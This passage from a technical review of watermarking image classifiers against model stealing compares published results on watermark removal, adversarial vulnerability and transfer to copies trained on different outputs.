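Researchers usually measure a stolen copy as soon as its training ends. A thief can modify the copy before selling it, so the watermark success rate of the fresh copy may be a poor guide to the rate the owner would measure later. The three measures also do not show whether the watermark made the protected model easier to fool, or whether the watermark would carry over to a copy trained on a different output of the same model.

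### Further processing after the theft

Xiao and colleagues extracted copies of watermarked CIFAR-10 models, then applied eight published backdoor-removal methods and a new one of their own, WRK. Each method could use 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The table gives average results for copies of the EWE and MEA-Defender models.

| Method applied to the copy | EWE: accuracy | WSR | MEA-Defender: accuracy | WSR |
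|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.15% | 99.65% | 82.15% | 99.20% |
| NC | 88.99% | 96.67% | 82.13% | 75.54% |
| I-BAU | 88.35% | 99.15% | 83.56% | 86.67% |
| BTI-DBF | 87.05% | 10.21% | 80.21% | 20.35% |
| CLP | 68.33% | 99.98% | 63.47% | 98.35% |
| Fine-pruning | 87.75% | 81.67% | 83.05% | 62.10% |
| NAD | 87.46% | 99.58% | 76.25% | 97.40% |
| SEAM | 88.57% | 10.23% | 80.15% | 35.54% |
| FST | 87.25% | 5.31% | 79.79% | 5.20% |
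| WRK | 88.51% | 5.88% | 81.35% | 4.76% |

BTI-DBF reduced EWE's watermark success rate (WSR) from 99.65% to 10.21%, and the copy lost only about two percentage points of accuracy, whereas NC left the WSR at 96.67%. An evaluator who tested NC, I-BAU and NAD would conclude that EWE's mark is almost permanent, while one who tested SEAM and FST would find it easy to remove.

Unmarked models give EWE's label to 17.53% of its triggers, so an owner cannot base a claim on a copy that does so for 10.21%. For MEA-Defender, the unmarked rate is only 0.96%. After BTI-DBF, its copy still showed the mark at about 21 times that rate, so an owner with enough triggers could probably still make a case.

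In Xiao and colleagues' figures, WRK brought the WSR below the rate of unmarked models for EWE and the margin-based watermark, but not for MEA-Defender (7.64% against 0.96%) or for Blend, a simpler backdoor (9.80% against 1.53%). They nevertheless state that it did so for every protected model. Three of the eight older methods, BTI-DBF, SEAM and FST, also pushed the WSR of the EWE copy below the unmarked rate, while the other five failed. Xiao and colleagues describe all eight as failing against entangled watermarks, such as EWE, which share internal features with the main task.

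Removal tests on the protected model cannot replace removal tests on the copy. After FST, EWE's WSR was 23.55% in the protected model and 5.31% in the copy. After fine-pruning, it was 99.99% in the protected model and 81.67% in the copy. Extraction may therefore have weakened the watermark in a way that the copy's WSR of 99.65% before these attacks did not show. MEA-Defender showed the opposite pattern after NC, with a WSR of 47.68% in the protected model and 75.54% in the copy.

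### Why some marks survive

Xiao and colleagues explain the resistance to many older methods by the overlap between the features that the network uses for triggers and those that it uses for ordinary images. Write $\bar h_l(T)$ for the average features of the triggers at layer $l$ of the network and $\bar h_l(X)$ for those of ordinary images. They measure the overlap as

$$E = \min_l \left|\cos\big(\bar h_l(T),\, \bar h_l(X)\big)\right|,$$

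where the cosine is 1 if the two averages point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The minimum means that the layer with the least overlap determines the score.

The overlap that lets a copy learn the mark also makes the mark hard to erase without damaging the main task. In their tests, the watermark success rate of copies dropped sharply once $E$ fell below 0.3. They also prove that a higher $E$ guarantees a higher value of a quantity that earlier researchers had linked to resistance to removal. The proof covers only fully connected networks, but the image experiments used convolutional ones.

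EWE and MEA-Defender share a weakness that the overlap does not protect against. Both give new labels to altered versions of ordinary images, so the model must switch classes somewhere between an ordinary image and its altered version. According to Xiao and colleagues, this makes the location of the mark predictable enough for an attacker to disturb it without knowing the triggers. Their explanation fits the success of WRK, which they based on it, but does not explain why FST, an older method, did equally well against both copies.

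### A mark made from a whole class

The proposed alternative, the Class-feature Watermark, uses no altered versions of ordinary images. For CIFAR-10, the owner takes 150 pictures from ten CIFAR-100 classes that do not occur in CIFAR-10 and gives them all the same label. The model learns to treat these pictures as one group, which an unmarked model is not trained to do. Two extra training goals increase the pictures' overlap with ordinary images and keep the pictures close together inside the network. With both goals, a copy of the model gave the watermark's label to 91.33% of the pictures, compared with 57.33% without them. Protected accuracy was 93.26%, compared with 93.55% for an unmarked model.

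Xiao and colleagues verify this watermark with a modified score. After a removal attempt, many of the pictures that lose the watermark's label get the same new label, so the score adds the share of pictures with that second label to the plain WSR. They report that copies score at least 70.15% on this two-label score after both extraction and WRK.

The table gives their results for three image datasets. CIFAR-20 groups the CIFAR-100 images into 20 broader classes, and Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The two-label columns cover copies made with two extraction attacks, MExMI and ActiveThief.

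| Dataset | Plain WSR, fresh copy | Plain WSR after WRK | Two-label score after WRK, MExMI | Two-label score after WRK, ActiveThief | Two-label score, unmarked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.20% | 65.60% | 79.33% | 74.67% | 12.00% |
| CIFAR-20 | 82.67% | 56.00% | 70.67% | 64.67% | 6.67% |
| Imagenette | 82.67% | 61.33% | 76.67% | 73.33% | 11.35% |

The 64.67% for CIFAR-20 is below the stated floor, and the lowest plain WSR is 56.00%. The watermark is still much more durable than the older ones in these tests, and this advantage does not depend on the new score. On CIFAR-10, its plain WSR after WRK was 65.60%, compared with 5.88% for EWE and 4.76% for MEA-Defender.

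An owner who uses the two-label score has to name the second label before testing a suspected model. Suppose an innocent model calls 40% of unfamiliar pictures "frog". If the owner chose "frog" as the second label after seeing the model's answers, the model would score at least 40%. Xiao and colleagues report that the owner can predict the second label from the watermark's label, which would allow the owner to commit to both in advance.

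### What T2S's survival tests cover

Mei and colleagues also processed their stolen copies, and T2S's mark survived everything they tried. A new copy extracted from the stolen one had a WSR between 96.73% and 100%. Storing the stolen copy's weights in 4 bits each left the WSR above 95%, although accuracy fell sharply. Pruning (setting the smallest weights to zero) left the WSR above 90% until more than 70% of the weights were removed, but accuracy began to fall steeply when 50% were removed.

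Mei and colleagues did not test dedicated backdoor-removal methods, so these results do not show that T2S would survive the methods that defeated EWE. EWE would also have looked durable if it had been tested only against pruning. Its watermark still worked on 99.98% of triggers after CLP and 81.67% after fine-pruning, both of which prune the network. By default, T2S adds a pattern to ordinary images and gives them a new label, so Xiao and colleagues' explanation implies that it has the same weakness.

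The missing measurement is the lowest WSR that remains after further processing that keeps the copy useful. With $g$ for a processing method, $A$ for accuracy and a limit of two percentage points, it is

$$\min_g \{\mathrm{WSR}(g(F_s)) : A(F_s) - A(g(F_s)) \le 2\}.$$

After this processing, the copies in the first table score 5.31% for EWE and 4.76% for MEA-Defender, though both scored above 99% when fresh. The evaluator should process independent models the same way, since the processing may also change how often they match the triggers.

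### Models that are easier to fool

A watermark can also make the protected model less secure for honest customers. In 2024, Zhu, Liang and colleagues, in *Reliable Model Watermarking*, compared how easily an attacker could make marked and unmarked models change their answers by altering a few pixels. If $\delta_j$ is the change to test image $t_j$, the attack success rate is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{top}\,F(t_j+\delta_j) \ne \mathrm{top}\,F(t_j)\big].$$

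They ran two attacks on Imagenette models. One applied the same pattern of up to 200 pixels, less than 0.5% of the picture, to every image. The other computed a separate change of up to 50 pixels for each image. The watermarks tested included RS, which its designers built to withstand small changes to the model's weights, and UAE, Zhu and colleagues' own proposal.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Attack success, one fixed pattern | Attack success, separate changes |
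|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 98.32% | 2.44% | 32.36% |
| EWE | 95.92% | 83.20% | 84.76% |
| RS | 97.24% | 71.04% | 72.48% |
| Margin-based | 89.80% | 12.28% | 38.88% |
| MEA-Defender | 87.92% | 67.08% | 80.08% |
| UAE | 98.00% | 2.52% | 21.20% |

Accuracy does not show how easily an attacker can fool a watermarked model. EWE lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, but the EWE model changed its answer on 83.20% of images when the attacker added one fixed pattern, compared with 2.44% for the unmarked model. Ranking the watermarks by accuracy would also be misleading. Of the four older watermarks, RS and EWE lowered accuracy the least, but their models were the easiest to fool with a fixed pattern. The margin-based watermark lowered accuracy by 8.5 points, and its model was the hardest to fool.

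Zhu and colleagues attribute the weakness to shortcuts. A model that memorises a trigger learns that a small detail can outweigh everything else in the picture. An attacker does not need the owner's exact trigger, because a rough match often has the same effect. Their results for individual classes support this. Attempts to make the model classify images of EWE's source class as its target class succeeded on 80.80% of the images, against 8.40% for an unmarked model. When the attacker aimed for no particular class, the model still assigned many of the altered images to the watermark's target class.

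The margin-based watermark probably did better because its training already includes deliberately altered triggers. To check this, Zhu and colleagues gave a margin-based model and an unmarked model the same protective training on altered images, and the margin-based model was still easier to fool.

### A watermark that sacrifices a class

Zhu and colleagues also built a deliberately crude watermark that would score very well on all three measures. They took unaltered CIFAR-100 images of one class, labelled them as another class and trained the model on them very often. In the extreme case, the model misclassified the entire class. A copy learned this error from the answers to ordinary queries and had a WSR close to 100%. Overall accuracy fell by only about one point, because the class is one of a hundred, but the service would be useless to customers who needed that class.

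Zhu and colleagues argue that other watermarks also survive extraction partly because the protected model misclassifies ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, MEA-Defender's protected model classified 95.31% of its training images correctly and the margin-based model 88.46%, while an ordinary network of this type gets almost all of them right. The thief in these tests queried with the training images, so the copy also learned from the wrong answers. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the extraction with only the images that the protected model had classified correctly, the WSR fell from 87.80% to 30.4% for the MEA-Defender copy and from 78.60% to 53.4% for the margin-based copy. Wrong answers to ordinary images therefore account for much of the transfer, though not all of it.

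Their broader claim, that stronger watermarks make models more vulnerable, is less convincing as a comparison between methods. A method can evidently make a model less secure without making its watermark more durable. On Imagenette, the protected RS and EWE models were the easiest to fool with a fixed pattern, yet their copies had a WSR of only 5.80% and 15.80%. The protected margin-based model was much harder to fool, and its copy had a WSR of 33.20%.

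UAE avoids teaching the model wrong answers. The owner uses an image generator to produce realistic pictures that ordinary classifiers tend to misclassify, and trains the protected model to label them correctly, which serves as the watermark. A better classifier might also label them correctly, so the owner takes the suspected model's accuracy on these pictures and subtracts its accuracy on a control set of similar pictures that fool the protected model. The difference was between −1% and 0.2% for unmarked models, and 88.00% on CIFAR-10 and 68.00% on Imagenette for copies extracted with the training images.

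To detect this side effect, an evaluator would need to report attack success on both the protected model and an unmarked model with the same architecture and training, using the same limit on the number of altered pixels. Reporting accuracy for each class would show whether any class had been sacrificed. A low attack success rate is only weak reassurance, because a better attack might find shortcuts that the tested ones missed. Neural Honeytrace alters the model's answers but not the model itself, so the evaluator would have to attack the complete service that customers use.

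A thief could use a marked copy to prepare attacks on the original service. Zhu and colleagues computed a misleading pattern on a copy of the MEA-Defender model and tested it on the protected model. It succeeded on 47.88% of images, compared with 15.88% for a pattern computed on an unmarked model. A high WSR on the copy might make such attacks more effective.

### The output that the thief copied

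Some services return an embedding as well as class probabilities. An embedding is the list of features that a network computes to describe an image, and customers can use it to search for similar pictures. A thief can train a copy to reproduce either output. Karim, Feigl and colleagues (2026), in *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark*, tested whether a watermark in one output reaches a copy trained on the other. Their watermark, TwinMark, puts the same secret 64-bit message into both the features and the logits, the scores from which class probabilities are computed.

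The feature mark uses 256 fixed images. Write $u(x)$ for the features of image $x$, scaled to length 1. The owner calculates

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{x} u(x)\,u(x)^{\top}, \qquad s_k = \mathrm{tr}(W_k\Sigma),$$

where $W_k$ is a matrix derived from the owner's secret key and $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The sign of $s_k$ gives bit $k$ of the message. A copy that closely reproduces the features also reproduces $\Sigma$, and with it most of the bits.

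The logit mark adds a small code to the logits, with a different pattern of signs for each class. The owner reads it by averaging the suspected model's logits over labelled images of each class. Both cases use ordinary photographs, so TwinMark needs no trigger set.

Karim and colleagues trained ten marked CIFAR-100 models, each with its own random seed and secret key, and made two copies of each. One copy learned from the marked model's features and the other from its logits, and both also learned from the true labels. An unmarked model should get about half of the 64 bits wrong, and 46 correct bits were enough for detection at a significance level of 0.001.

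| Copy trained on | Accuracy | Feature mark: wrong bits | Copies detected | Logit mark: wrong bits | Copies detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 58.15% | 3.44% | 10 of 10 | 49.53% | 0 of 10 |
| Logits | 59.12% | 49.84% | 0 of 10 | 11.09% | 10 of 10 |

The two kinds of copy differ by less than one point in accuracy, but each carries only the mark from the output it was trained to imitate. Models with a single mark gave the same result. When a model had only the feature mark, 48.12% of the bits extracted from copies trained on its logits were wrong, and the owner detected none of these copies.

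The separation is notable because every copy started from the same initial weights as its protected model. Karim and colleagues cite earlier research in which shared initial weights allowed a student to pick up traits that did not appear in the outputs it imitated. That did not happen here. Copies also did not need shared weights to inherit the marks, since 39 of 40 copies with other architectures carried the mark of the output they had imitated.

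A watermark does not always carry over to a copy, even when it marks the output the copy is trained on. Karim and colleagues also tested CosWM, an older watermark that adds a wave-like signal to the class probabilities. They detected it in nine of ten protected models but in none of the copies, including those trained on the probabilities. When they added a logit mark to a finished model instead of training the model with it, they detected the mark in only two of ten copies.

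An evaluation should therefore give a detection rate for every combination of copied output and mark, as in the table above. For a trigger-set watermark, it should measure WSR separately on copies trained on each output that the service offers. An owner who sells both probabilities and embeddings cannot tell from the WSR of copies trained on probabilities whether the watermark would be detected in copies trained on embeddings.

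### TwinMark's costs and limits

TwinMark lowered the accuracy of the protected model by 1.29 percentage points, from 62.64% to 61.35%, and the accuracy of copies trained on features by only 0.04 points. But the features became less useful. Karim and colleagues classified each test image by finding the five labelled images with the most similar features. Accuracy on this nearest-neighbour test was 4.36 points lower for copies of marked models than for copies of unmarked ones, and 1.91 points lower for the protected models themselves. A customer who used the features for image search would notice that loss, but it would not show up in classification accuracy.

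The owner can read the feature mark only if the suspected service exposes its features in the expected coordinates. A copy that exposes the same information in other coordinates can escape detection without losing accuracy. A service could also treat the 256 fixed images differently from all others, because these images are not secret. To read the logit mark, the owner needs all the logits or all the probabilities, and Karim and colleagues exclude services that return hard labels or only the few most probable classes.

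They also tested five ways of processing the copies after extraction. Four of them removed the logit mark from all ten copies trained on logits, while the feature mark remained detectable in all ten copies trained on features. The processing lowered the copies' accuracy by 11 to 19 points. Copies of unmarked models lost about as much, so the loss comes from the processing rather than the watermark. Fine-pruning, one of the four, had left EWE's mark on 81.67% of triggers in tests by Xiao and colleagues, so a method that fails against one watermark may still work against another.

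Ten unmarked models and their copies produced no false detections, but with only ten models, the 95% confidence upper bound on the false positive rate is about 26%. The protected models were also fairly weak. Mei and colleagues reached 70.02% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a marked network of the same architecture, nearly nine points higher, and it is uncertain whether TwinMark would reduce accuracy as little or transfer to copies as well in a model that accurate.
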